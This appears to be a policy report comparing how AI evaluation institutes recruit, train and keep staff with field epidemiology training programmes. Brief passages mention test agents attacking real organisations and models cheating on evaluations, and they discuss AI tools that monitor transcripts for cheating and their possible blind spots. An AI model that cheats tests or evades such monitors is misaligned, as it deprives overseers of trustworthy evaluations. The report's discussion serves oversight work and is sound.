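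All staff must be EU citizens, which shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the most sought-after European specialists tend to go to the United States for the money, or to cities such as London and Paris. The office is also under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any rule requires this balance and called it an implicit political desire.

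The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire more freely than the AI Office. It can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles and sponsor their visas. The AI Office could not have hired Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined AISI from Harvard and leads its red team.

In the United States, NIST advertised the Frontier Assessment job under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when there is a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, officials do not score or rank applicants or give military veterans the usual preference, and everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes straight to the hiring manager. Applicants must still meet the citizenship requirement and wait for security clearance. Federal hiring in general "typically takes months", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how to bring in AI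 security specialists during a crisis.

A fast legal route for hiring is of little use without vacancies, and all six CAISI teams were listed as "not hiring at this time" when NIST updated the careers page on 30 September 2026.

### Recruiting skills and teaching them

All three bodies mostly look for people who can already do the work. NIST asks for specialised experience and does not accept education as a substitute. The AI Office lists ten specialisms it is looking for, from interpretability to chip supply chains. AISI gives its staff five days a year and a stipend for learning, which is enough to keep existing skills current but far too little to develop new ones.

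The evaluation bodies do some training. *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher's account of the institute, recommends it to people early in their careers, partly for the mentoring from senior scientists. At CAISI, the Applied Systems team takes research associates through a National Academies programme with two intakes a year, and NIST lists that route even though the team has no vacancies. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, helped create training that reached more than 400 civil servants, but it was meant to give them a basic understanding of frontier AI. None of the three appears to have published results from a scheme that turns novices into evaluators.

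### Who has left, and after how long

No public figure is known for how many evaluators leave AISI, the AI Office or CAISSI each year, or for how long they stay. British departments usually report staff turnover for the department as a whole, and a rate covering all of DSIT's civil servants would be a poor guide to turnover among a hundred researchers. The government's website now lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, so its staff may next appear in a different department's accounts, which would make turnover harder to track over time.

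Changes in headcount show only the difference between arrivals and departures, so they do not reveal how many people left. If AISI's technical staff grew from 90 to 105 in a year, it could have hired 20 people and lost five, about one in twenty of its staff, or hired 60 and lost 45, almost half.

Even with a complete list of leavers, their average stay would make the typical stay at AISI look too short. AISI is three years old, so nobody who has left can have stayed longer than that, and the people who will stay longest are still there.

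The remaining evidence is a handful of named cases. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer checked, while Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit. Wallich left AISI for the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit. None of these people went to an AI company, but the sample is tiny, and because reporters found them by looking at the public bodies, it would not include someone who left AISI quietly for a developer.

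Leadership changes are easier to trace. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within DSIT in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, previously head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Turnover at the top has been brisk, though Ilott and Leung stayed in government. The US centre has been less stable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and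 the Associated Press mentions other departures without giving a number.

### Complaints about promotion and clearance

Of AISI's former employees, Wallich has spoken most directly about working conditions. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he said that rigid promotion structures in the British public sector can frustrate staff. AISI's pay scale may be one reason. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, and beyond Level 7 staff can earn more only by joining the senior leadership, which may not suit a good researcher who wants to keep testing models.

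He also criticised removing names from applications and using the same standard panel for every candidate. Both practices are meant to make selection fair, but they can lead recruiters to miss people with unusual technical skills. In a field this small, a name may be the quickest way to find a candidate's published work. Class Approvals avoid part of this problem, and Wallich cited them as evidence that AISI could still attract strong specialists.

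His complaint about security clearance is the most serious for evaluation. Vetting is slow, and experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. Under AISI's general guidance, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence and the highest at least ten, but its August 2026 advert asked for five years for the middle level. So AISI can hire a foreign specialist for some roles within weeks, but she may wait years before she can work with secret intelligence about attackers. However open its recruitment is, AISI would need some staff with long British residence for that work.

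*Reflections on AISI* is more positive. Its author thinks bureaucratic friction has in many ways fallen over time, because an institute that gets results with its unusual freedoms tends to be given more of them. The Commission's decision to expand Class Approvals fits that description. But the author was encouraging readers to apply for jobs at AISI, and Wallich had already left, so each had some reason to see one side more clearly.

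### Output and other explanations

Staffing records are almost no guide to how good the evaluations are. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with perhaps an eighth of the money. These counts don't show that the US centre is far more efficient, because one evaluation might be an afternoon of standard questions and another might be weeks of building a simulated network, and neither body publishes the staff time behind each. A better measure would be how often a body's evaluators missed something that outsiders later found.

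The records also cannot show how hiring would have gone under different conditions. AISI has hired technical staff faster than the AI Office, and it pays more. It is also open to foreigners, started with about twice the money and is based in a city where AI researchers already live. Hogarth attributes much of its success to its freedom from normal bureaucracy. With only two organisations and at least five differences between them, no one can tell how much of the faster hiring is due to higher pay. Doubling the AI Office's salaries might do little while the citizenship rule and the months of waiting remain.

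Class Approvals have spread to other British organisations, which allows a fairer test. Officials could compare similar technical posts, on similar pay, that were filled with and without open competition. For each group, they could count how many candidates accepted and how many were still in the job two years later. The Commission already requires regular reports on these appointments, so some of the data may exist.

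## How field epidemiologists learn on the job

AI evaluation bodies mostly hire people who already have the skills they need, whereas health ministries have spent decades training their own. In a field epidemiology training programme (FETP), health professionals spend a short time in the classroom, then investigate real outbreaks under supervision. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* (Flint, Housen and colleagues, 2025) counts 98 such programmes with more than 20,000 graduates. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded the first, the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), in 1951. According to the CDC Foundation podcast episode *On the Case with a Disease Detective*, the Korean War had made Americans afraid of biological attack, and CDC's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, argued that if the threat was real, the country would need people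 who could investigate it.

### Three lengths of training

Advanced programmes last two years and mostly prepare people for national work, Intermediate programmes last six to twelve months, and Frontline programmes last three months. Frontline trainees are district health officials who keep their jobs during the course. CDC promoted Frontline training after the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa because the epidemic had exposed a shortage of local officials able to investigate an outbreak (Collins, Diallo and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of the first two Frontline cohorts*).

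Ethiopia's Frontline course has three workshops that take up to 14 days in total. Trainees spend the other eight to ten weeks in their own districts, practising what they learned in the most recent workshop. Applicants must have at least six months' experience as a surveillance officer, the official who collects and checks reports of disease, and must be willing to serve for at least a year after enrolling.

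In most FETPs, trainees spend 75–80% of their time in the field. They advance by showing that they can do a set list of tasks, and a mentor watches and corrects them. *Development of an impact evaluation framework and planning tool* (Flint, Jack and colleagues, 2025) notes that mentors and supervisors have to spend a lot of time on this, so cohorts are small and the cost per trainee is high.

### One officer's two years in the EIS

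Most applicants to the EIS need a doctorate, though nurses and physician assistants can apply with a lower degree and a licence. A master's degree in public health is not enough on its own, according to CDC's *Fellow Eligibility & Requirements*. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that CDC chose 47 officers from 340 applicants for the class of 2025 and 40 from 274 for 2026, about one in seven each time. Of the 95 officers serving in July 2025, 53 worked at CDC's own sites and most of the others worked in state and local health departments. An officer posted to another agency has at least two experienced supervisors there and one at CDC, according to an archived copy of CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

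New officers in CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) take a one-month course in July, a week on communication in October, and a week on subjects such as leadership and scientific writing the following August. Courses and e-learning make up about 10% of the training, and the rest is work under supervisors who are usually former EIS officers. CDC's *What Fellows Do* lists nine activities that officers perform during the two years. Three are technical: taking part in field investigations, analysing epidemiological data and evaluating a surveillance system (the routine reporting through which officials notice disease). The other six involve communication, such as writing journal papers and explaining science to the public.

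Julia Petras joined in July 2021. She had been a nurse in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, where she watched a World Health Organization epidemiologist lead the response to a diphtheria outbreak, and she earned a master's degree before applying. CDC assigned her to its Bacterial Special Pathogens Branch. In a talk to colleagues, Petras (2023) recalled that her first day included a briefing for the FBI on melioidosis, a tropical disease whose bacterium could be used as a biological weapon. One strain of the bacterium eventually infected four people in four states, two of whom died. None of them had ever left the United States or met the others.

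Petras and her team worked through the possible sources. Soil from the yard of one victim, a five-year-old boy in Georgia, tested negative, which made the local environment unlikely. Some patients' relatives had antibodies to the bacterium, which made infection in hospital unlikely. The leading theory was an imported product, and the team suspected the boy had inhaled it because the bacterium had reached his brain. They went back to his home to collect any liquids that could be sprayed, and CDC's laboratory found the bacterium in an aromatherapy spray made in India. A senior CDC official remembered coming in one weekend during the search and finding Petras and her supervisor at a whiteboard, working out which questions to answer next.

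In May 2022, Mississippi reported a patient with a different strain, which matched that of a man who had fallen ill in 2020 and lived seven miles away. Petras and a laboratory colleague sampled the new patient's home, yard and fishing spots, and on their last day the earlier patient let them sample his property too. Three samples from there matched both men's infections. Nobody had previously found the bacterium in the environment of the continental United States. Petras published two studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and in June 2023 she described the investigations to congressional staff, according to a CDC photo caption. She finished the programme that year and became an epidemiologist in CDC's influenza branch.

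CDC publicises her story because the investigations succeeded, and most officers' two years are probably less eventful. But from her first week she was doing work that CDC needed done, with an experienced supervisor close by.

### What graduates say they learned

Most of the evidence on what trainees learn comes from asking them. In the largest study, *Field Epidemiology Training Program global evaluation* (Moore, Rémy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,493 graduates of CDC-supported Intermediate and Advanced programmes in 49 countries. Of these, 87% felt able to use the skills independently or as experts, and 71% found them very or extremely relevant to their work. The survey, conducted in spring 2022, reached graduates partly through other graduates, so it probably over-represented people who valued the training and kept in touch with their classmates. Weighting the answers to match the known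 make-up of the graduate population does not remove that bias. The survey also did not measure how confident untrained colleagues were.

For *The United Kingdom Field Epidemiology Training Programme*, Dey, Brown and colleagues (2019) held eight focus groups with 38 staff at training sites, interviewed ten senior officials and experts, and surveyed 37 current trainees and graduates, 28 of whom replied. Of the 25 who answered questions about particular tasks, 24 felt at least somewhat prepared to manage acute problems such as outbreaks, but only 18 felt prepared to provide the scientific basis for policy decisions. Staff said the host teams benefited too, because supervisors had to refresh their own knowledge in order to teach and teams began using the programme's case studies to train other staff. All of this evidence is opinion, and the site supervisors chose who joined the focus groups.

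### What evaluators observed

In Guinea, Collins and colleagues interviewed 50 of the first 54 Frontline graduates and 37 of their supervisors, and visited 50 health facilities where graduates had done fieldwork. On a scale from one to five, graduates rated their ability to investigate outbreaks at 2.2 before the course and 4.2 after it. They gave both ratings seven to eleven months after finishing, so they may have underestimated their earlier skill. At 96% of the facilities, staff had case definitions (the criteria for counting a patient as a case) posted or within easy reach. Only 54% had the list of diseases that staff must report, 22% had graphs of disease trends, and 16% had a log of rumoured outbreaks. Nobody had recorded what the facilities had before the course, and a missing graph may be due to a lack of electricity or paper more than a lack of skill.

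Roka, in *Impact Evaluation of the Kenya Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Program*, surveyed all 215 people who graduated in 2014 and 2015, and 103 replied. The share of monthly reports their health facilities submitted on time rose from 30% at the start to 70% six months after the course and 75% after 18 months. A score for data quality stayed at about 75% for a year and then rose to 84.5%. That delay is strange for an effect of a three-month course, and a later training course or a change in the health system could explain the rise just as well.

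Roka acknowledges that graduates reported most of these Kenyan figures themselves. The study had no comparison group, and Roka worked for the training programme. The paper also gives standard deviations of 180 and 624 for the on-time reporting percentages, although a percentage cannot have a standard deviation much above 50. They may be mislabelled variances. The most interesting result for course designers is that some skills faded. Graduates rated their field investigation skills at 2.3 before the course, 3.5 just after it and 2.7 at least 18 months later, while their ratings for statistics and Excel kept rising.

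The best comparison of trained and untrained officers comes from Ethiopia. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia* (Kebebew, Takele and colleagues, 2022) compared 74 trained surveillance officers with 76 untrained officers from neighbouring districts. Data collectors inspected the reports at each office and rated their quality. They found 75% of the last 12 weekly reports at the trained officers' offices and 61% at the untrained officers' offices. Trained officers wrote better summary reports and drew better graphs. Their outbreak reports were not significantly better, and they were about as likely as untrained officers to have investigated cases of the most urgent diseases (93% against 91%).

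Kebebew and colleagues randomly sampled trained and untrained officers, but nobody had assigned the training at random. The trained group had more degrees and about a year's more experience, and 85% of them had taken a separate four-day surveillance course, compared with 49% of the untrained group. Trained officers submitted 87% of their reports on time, against 80% for untrained officers. The published p-value of 0.035 for that gap is what a one-sided test would give. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is not significant at the conventional threshold. The training probably improved routine reporting, but by less than the trained officers' own ratings suggest.

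### How little is known about lasting effects

The framework by Flint, Jack and colleagues separates three kinds of result. Outputs are what a programme produces, such as investigations and papers. Outcomes are its short- and medium-term effects, such as more punctual reporting. Impacts are sustained changes, such as fewer people falling ill. The Kenyan, Guinean and Ethiopian studies measured outputs and outcomes.

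Flint and colleagues searched for every evaluation of a whole programme published in English by the end of 2022 and found 16. Only four assessed long-term impact, and one of those, the British study, relied on opinions. None of the 16 assigned training at random, and only the Ethiopian study had a comparison group of untrained officers. Four included the caveat that the changes could not be credited to the training alone. The results were overwhelmingly positive, but programmes may be less willing to publish negative ones, and the reviewers knew of unpublished, confidential evaluations.

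Al Nsour, Khasawneh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of field epidemiology training programs*, concluded more confidently from 12 studies that the programmes have a positive impact. Most of their evidence came from reports by graduates and supervisors, and one of the 12 studies was the lead author's own. Their review is more useful for its list of problems, such as mentors in Ethiopia having too little time for trainees and trainees in Tanzania having trouble finding a mentor during fieldwork.

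Flint, Jack and colleagues propose ways to judge impact without a control group. Evaluators can check whether changes came when the programme's theory predicted, and whether the places expected to do best did so. If both are true, a causal claim is more plausible, but other causes can't be ruled out. *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* (Brinkwirth, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) assessed Germany's programme by reviewing its outputs, surveying graduates and holding a workshop with health officials. Even after three decades, the assessment relied largely on the programme's own output and people close to it.

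### An apprenticeship for AI evaluators

No government is known to run an equivalent of the Field Epidemiology Training Programs for AI evaluators, so any design for one extrapolates from epidemiology. Following the example of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a government could recruit people who already have a doctorate or equivalent experience in machine learning, security, biology or statistics, and teach them the skills they lack.

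For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of an outbreak could be an unreleased model arriving for testing, or an incident such as the attack by AISI's own test agents on real organisations. Trainees would have enough of these to learn from. AISI tested more than 30 models in under three years, so a two-year trainee could see about 20. In *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*, trainees reported 145 outbreak investigations, about six each if the total covers the survey's 24 respondents. But if a company withheld its models, that would interrupt training as well as testing.

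AI evaluators could repeat past evaluations, an advantage over epidemiologists, who cannot rerun an outbreak. A trainee could test an older model without seeing the original results, and a supervisor could compare the scores. If experienced staff had got a model through 22 steps of a simulated attack and the trainee got it through only nine, the trainee would have something specific to fix. Repeating the exercise every six months would measure skill directly, which the FETP studies rarely did.

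A supervisor would need to have taken several models through a complete evaluation, and few people have. Under an arrangement like the EIS's, a trainee could work at a cyber security or health agency, with one supervisor there and another at the evaluation body. The agency would gain someone who understands frontier models, and the trainee would learn what officials do with a warning. With about 100 technical staff, AISI could perhaps supervise 20 trainees at a time, though high turnover would quickly use up the supervisors' time.

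The required products translate fairly directly:

| EIS activity | Possible equivalent for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|
| Take part in a field investigation | Help test an unreleased model or trace the cause of an incident |
| Design and interpret an analysis | Design a test of one ability and state how uncertain the result is |
| Evaluate a surveillance system | Check how often an automated grader misses cheating |
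| Write a scientific paper | Publish a test method that outsiders can repeat |
| Write a concise public health update | Write a one-page warning for officials who must act on it |
| Explain science to a lay audience | Brief a minister or a parliamentary committee |

Secrecy would make publishing harder for AI evaluators than for epidemiologists. EIS officers send their work to journals, where outsiders can criticise it, but much of AISI's work stays private. Trainees working on classified tests would need security-cleared reviewers from outside their own team, or their mistakes might go unnoticed.

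Government evaluators currently get much less training than field epidemiologists. The introductory course that Wallich helped create for British civil servants is useful for people who read evaluations but does not teach anyone to run one. AISI allows its staff ten days of learning over two years, while the EIS spends roughly ten weeks of its two years on instruction. The research associateships at the US centre are closest to an apprenticeship, because associates work inside a team that builds evaluations. However, NIST's description does not list tasks that every associate must master, and without such a list it is hard to tell whether an associate has become an evaluator.

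No evaluation body appears to have an equivalent of the Frontline course either. A three-month course could teach security staff at other agencies to run standard tests on the AI systems their departments buy, leaving the hardest work on frontier models to a few specialists. Because the security staff would keep their jobs, the course would not depend on persuading AI researchers to take a pay cut.

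### Whether AI changes too fast for a two-year apprenticeship

AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, a trainee who started a two-year programme when models could complete one-hour tasks would finish when they could complete tasks of about 34 hours. Tests also lose their usefulness, as AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks already has. A syllabus written at the start would be badly out of date before the programme ended.

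EIS training partly keeps up with new problems because 90% of it is current work. Petras needed to know how to eliminate possible sources of melioidosis and whom to ask for help, but she didn't need a course on the disease before investigating it. Evaluators likewise need lasting habits, such as asking whether a low score reflects the model or the test, and recording what they tried. The comparison is imperfect because interviewing families works much as it did in 1951, while a technique for getting past one model's safeguards may fail on the next.

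The Kenyan ratings suggest a second risk, that people forget skills they seldom use. Officials' field investigation skills declined after the course, but their Excel skills, which they probably used every week, did not. An evaluator who learns to build secure test environments and then spends a year writing reports could lose the skill while the tools for it change. Regular practice on new models after graduation would probably help more than a longer initial course.

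Supervisors' knowledge also goes out of date, and a trainee fresh from a university laboratory may know a newer technique than their supervisor. British host teams valued the new methods trainees brought, so an apprenticeship can help keep supervisors current. The speed of change is therefore a good argument against a fixed syllabus or a long spell in the classroom, but a weak one against two years of supervised work. A sensible programme would let trainees qualify as soon as they complete the required products, and would review the list of products every few months.

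### Reading transcripts with AI tools

AI may also take over some of the work that trainees would be learning, such as reading test transcripts for signs of cheating. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the record of one attempt could run to roughly 75 million words. Much of that may have been the model rereading its own earlier work. But even if only a hundredth was new text, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read the new text from one attempt and about three months of full-time work to read it for all ten.

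Language models can search transcripts and flag suspicious passages, so evaluators will spend less time reading and more time checking the tool. To check it, they need to read some transcripts that it did not flag. If an evaluator reads 60 of these, chosen at random, and finds no cheating, up to about 5% of unflagged transcripts could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level. She can also insert known examples of cheating and count how many the tool catches.

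To evaluate a surveillance system, graduates of Frontline field epidemiology training in Guinea compared the reports that clinics sent in with the clinics' own registers, and resolved any differences with the staff. They could do this because they knew what a register should look like. Similarly, a trainee AI evaluator who had only read an AI tool's summaries would not know what was missing from them, so she should read raw transcripts for her first few months, even though using the tool would be faster. She should also learn to use tools built on models from more than one company, because a model asked to check its own maker's latest product may have the same blind spots.

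## Career surveys of who stays in public service

A two-year apprenticeship is worth its cost to a government only if enough graduates go on working there. Nobody has followed AI evaluators long enough to measure how many stay, but field epidemiology programmes have tracked their graduates for years. Most report that the great majority stay, but this usually means staying in public health, which includes charities, universities and some companies. The share who stay in government is lower, sometimes by half or more.

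### CDC's 90% and 97%

CDC has given two figures for how many graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), its two-year programme for disease investigators, stay in public health. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* (2024) reports that 97% of recent graduates continue in "public health-related positions", and a CDC fact sheet, *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025), repeats that number. CDC did not explain the 97% in either document. By February 2026 it was giving approximately 90%.

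The 90% comes from a survey that CDC summarises on its alumni page, *What's Next?*. In late 2023 CDC surveyed the classes of 2016, 2018 and 2020 online, about five, three and one years after they finished. Of 200 people, 156 (78%) answered at least some of the questions. If the 90% applies to all 156, about 140 of them worked in public health. The share for all 200 would then be between 70%, if every non-respondent had left the field, and 92%, if every non-respondent had stayed.

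The figure also combines very different employers, since a graduate at CDC and one at a university can both hold a public health-related job. CDC says many alumni become leaders in the pharmaceutical and insurance industries, but it is unclear whether the figure includes those jobs.

*Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (2022) covers 353 people who had held one of five kinds of senior post, such as state epidemiologist or director of a CDC centre. EIS alumni made up 185 of them (52%). That is impressive for a small programme, but it is weak evidence about retention, because the EIS has trained about 4,000 people and could have lost most of them while still supplying half the leaders. The researchers acknowledge that they had no long-run career records. The result is mildly encouraging for an AI evaluation body, since a few graduates who stay and rise could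 matter more than how long the average graduate stays.

### Three years after training

CDC also runs the Public Health Associate Program, which places people with a recent bachelor's or master's degree in health departments and non-governmental organisations for two years. In *Tracking Public Health Workforce Retention*, Wigington, Colman and colleagues (2019) surveyed the 100 associates who finished in August 2014. They asked the same questions at completion and one and three years later, and analysed responses from the 76 people who answered all three times.

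Among those with jobs, the share working in public health was 100% at completion, 86% after a year and 68% after three years. However, many associates were studying when the programme ended and found jobs later, so the group with jobs grew. Counting people gives a different picture:

| Of 76 associates | At completion | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in any field | 43 | 51 | 56 |
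| Employed in public health | 43 | 44 | 38 |
| In public health, for any government | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| In public health, for the federal government | 30 | 25 | 12 |

The number in public health fell only from 43 to 38. The number working for the federal government, which had paid for the training, fell from 30 to 12, while the number working for state and local governments rose from 8 to 21. So the public sector kept 33 of the 76 (43%), and the federal government kept 12 (16%).

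Wigington and colleagues suggest that temporary contracts may explain part of the federal loss. CDC had hired this cohort on appointments limited to five years, and the last survey took place five years after they started, so some associates may have left because their jobs ended. The AI Office's contract agents face a similar cut-off after six years.

The best evidence on how long EIS officers stay at CDC covers only foreign officers. *Characterizing the Role of International Graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service* used CDC's workforce database and exit surveys. The classes of 2009 to 2017 included 85 officers who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and job data existed for 78. Of these, 65 (83%) took a job at CDC after training. Their median employment there was 5.2 years, including the two years in the programme.

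That leaves about 3.2 years after graduation. If half of the 65 had left by then, CDC still had about 42% of the 78. Officers who were still at CDC when the researchers counted would raise that share. Foreign officers may also differ from American ones, because a visa can tie them to an employer or force them to leave. Even so, 42% after three years is a more useful planning figure for an evaluation body than 90% "in public health", because it measures retention by the employer that did the training.

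### What counts as staying: South Africa

The share of graduates from South Africa's programme who stayed in public service depends heavily on how public service is defined. The programme's records list employers for 75 graduates of the 2007–2016 cohorts. Thirty-two worked at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases, a state-linked body that does much of what CDC does in the United States. Another 21 worked for non-governmental organisations, 18 for government departments and four for universities. Three of the 18 in government worked for Liberia or Burkina Faso, which had sent them to be trained.

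Earlier accounts of the same programme used broader definitions of staying. *Public health systems strengthening in Africa* reported that 24 of the first 30 graduates had found work in South Africa's public health sector, including the state laboratory service. *South Africa field epidemiology training program* reported that 59 of 66 employed graduates were working in South Africa.

| What counts as staying | Graduates | Share |
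|---|---|---|
| Working in South Africa | 59 of 66 | 89% |
| Working in the South African public health sector | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Working for any government department or the state-linked institute | 50 of 75 | 67% |
| Working for any government department | 18 of 75 | 24% |
| Working for a South African government department | 15 of 75 | 20% |

The counts come from different years and cohorts, so the definition does not explain the whole gap, but the last three rows describe the same 75 people.

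The narrowest definition is unfair to the programme because it excludes the institute, which is publicly run and where 21 of the 35 epidemiologists were graduates. By the same logic, an evaluator at a national laboratory would have left public service. The 67% is probably the fairest figure for public employment. An AI evaluation body would have to decide which employers count as public service before it reported any results, because an evaluator might move to a state-funded research centre, a regulator abroad or a non-profit tester, and only some of those moves are losses to the government that trained her.

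### Uganda, Zimbabwe and Germany

In *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010) tracked all 261 graduates who had enrolled in the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes between 1993 and 2004. They counted graduates as retained if they worked in their home country for at least three years after graduation, and 223 (85%) did. The programmes' administrators updated their lists of graduates by phone and email every year, which avoids some of the non-response that weakens a one-off survey.

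The health ministries employed 105 of the 223, which is 40% of all 261 graduates, although the paper gives 46.2%. Local governments and other ministries employed 21 more, bringing the government total to 126 of 261 (48%). Most of the others who stayed worked for non-governmental organisations, universities or international agencies. Only eight had gone to the private sector.

The average also combines cohorts with different retention rates. Almost everyone who enrolled after 2002 was still in the country, as expected of people who had graduated only a few years earlier. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five cohorts, 11 were in Zimbabwe, 11 were abroad and four had died. A fast-growing programme's overall retention rate will look better simply because many of its graduates are recent.

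Of these programmes, Germany's is closest to the case of a rich government competing for scientists. Brinkwirth and colleagues received survey responses from 91 of its 126 graduates, of whom 64 (70%) worked in the German public health service. Of these, 44 worked at national level, 17 at state level and only four at local level, with one person working at two levels. Another 15 respondents worked in sectors outside public health and research.

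If none of the 35 graduates who did not reply worked in the public health service, the true share would be 51%, and if all of them did, it would be 79%. The lower half of that range is more likely because the researchers recruited through the national institute's staff mailing list, the state training sites and the alumni network, which reach people who stayed more easily than people who left for industry years ago. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the retention figure.

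Applicants to these programmes are also self-selected. Brinkwirth and colleagues say applicants were probably already committed to public health, and they decline to credit the programme with keeping them there. Mukanga and colleagues contrast their 85% with studies in which about 40% of African medical graduates had gone abroad. But the Ugandan and Zimbabwean programmes took only people with at least two years' field experience after their first degree, who by then had careers and families at home. Many doctors who wanted to emigrate would already have gone.

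Some often-quoted figures have even less evidence behind them. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80% of recent graduates still work for their health ministry "or equivalent", but gives no count to support this. *Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program* (Bonkano Laurent Comlan, Frimpong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80–90% of Ghana's 192 graduates serve in their countries' ministries, but does not say how they were tracked.

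### What programmes did to hold people

The simplest way to keep graduates in public service is to have a job ready for them. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the ministry, the university and other partners agreed what careers graduates would have while setting up the programmes, so posts were available when people finished. Mukanga and colleagues think this was probably a major reason that people stayed. Doctors stayed at higher rates than other graduates (91% against 88% in Uganda, 80% against 71% in Zimbabwe), and they suggest this was because doctors had clearer career paths in public health. In South Africa, staff and graduates complained that epidemiologists had no defined career path and that departments lacked money to hire them.

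Some countries went further and made the training count towards promotion. They created posts such as provincial epidemiologist for graduates, or added the programme's certificate to the requirements for existing posts. An AI evaluation body could similarly create a senior evaluator grade that people reach by testing models, without having to manage staff. Wallich's complaint about promotion at AISI suggests some evaluators would value this.

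A third approach is to train people who already have a public job. The European Union's fellowship has one track for staff nominated by their own country and another for people who train abroad. In *Field Epidemiology and Public Health Microbiology training*, a 2021 survey of 281 alumni, 77% of people on the national track took their first job afterwards in their country of citizenship, against 38% on the other track. Most national-track fellows had returned to their previous jobs. The difference therefore comes largely from who joined each track, but a government can choose whom it trains. It would probably keep more evaluators by training security engineers it already employs than by recruiting doctoral students who are also applying to AI companies.

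Where people train also seems to affect where they later work. Of the EIS alumni who became state epidemiologists, 66% had spent their two years in a state or local health department, although officers who wanted such careers may have sought those placements. In the class of 2025, 26 of 47 officers were working outside CDC, compared with 16 of 48 in the previous class, so CDC may keep fewer of them even if as many stay in public health.

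Alumni networks are cheap, and nearly every programme has one. The EIS Alumni Association runs a worldwide directory, and CDC finds that word of mouth is the strongest influence on people's decisions to apply. When CDC paused its national nutrition survey in March 2020, Cynthia Ogden, who ran the survey's analysis branch, used her contacts among EIS graduates to find places that needed its mobile laboratories for COVID-19 testing. A network of former AI evaluators could also bring in recruits and expertise, including from people who have left government. Some members would work for the companies being evaluated, however, so the evaluation body would need rules about what current staff could discuss with them.

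These career studies involve few service agreements, in which trainees promise to work for a set time in return for training. Ethiopia's Frontline course asks trainees to serve for a year from enrolment. Binding obligations are more common in American cybersecurity scholarships.

None of these studies isolates the effect of any single measure, because programmes adopted several at once and no researcher compared graduates who had a post waiting with similar graduates who did not. The closest thing to a test is a change in the Public Health Associate Program. Associates who finished in 2015 or later could move straight into permanent federal jobs, while the class of 2014 could not. Wigington and colleagues expected the change to raise CDC's share and planned to track later classes in the same way. If federal employment after three years were much higher in those classes than the 12 of 76 in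 the class of 2014, access to permanent jobs would be the most plausible reason, though the job market also changed between the 2014 and later classes.

### Why the EIS shrank

A programme that keeps its graduates can still lose its funding. The EIS classes of 2022 and 2023 together had 172 officers, and those of 2024 and 2025 had 95, a fall of 45%.

| Class | Applicants | Officers selected |
|---|---|---|
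| 2023 | 306 | 86 |
| 2024 | 316 | 50 |
| 2025 | 340 | 47 |
| 2026 | 274 | 40 |

CDC's update of 5 April 2024 had already set that year's class at 50, more than nine months before President Trump took office, so his administration's cuts to CDC did not cause the main drop. There was also no shortage of candidates, as applications had risen slightly.

CDC gave no reason for the smaller class. Money is the most likely one, because it was the reason last time. Infectious Disease News' *What are the downstream effects of smaller EIS class sizes?* (2017) reported that budget concerns had cut the 2017 class by ten, to 71. Ali Khan, a former officer, wrote there that CDC had "cobbled together" the programme's money from various streams, so the number of officers depended on which streams lost funding. In *Public Health Workforce* (2023), CDC sought $30 million more for its workforce programmes,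 including the EIS, for fiscal 2024. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* lists $71 million for the public health workforce in 2025, 2026 and the 2027 request. A flat budget pays for fewer people each year as salaries rise, but it would not shrink a class by 42% in one year. Losing one of the funding streams Khan described might, though that is a guess.

Politics then put the smaller programme at risk. In February 2025, managers told the class of 2024 to expect termination emails that afternoon, The Japan Times reported. The emails did not come, and CDC told Healio that every officer still had a job (*CDC disease detectives 'remain in their positions,' agency says*, 2025). A few months later, a federal hiring freeze threatened to stop the next class from starting. The health department granted an exemption after delays (CBS News, *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting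 cut to program*). Officials blamed the delays partly on a mix-up inside CDC and partly on the lack of a director to sign decisions. The class of 2026, probably the first to apply after these events, drew 19% fewer applicants.

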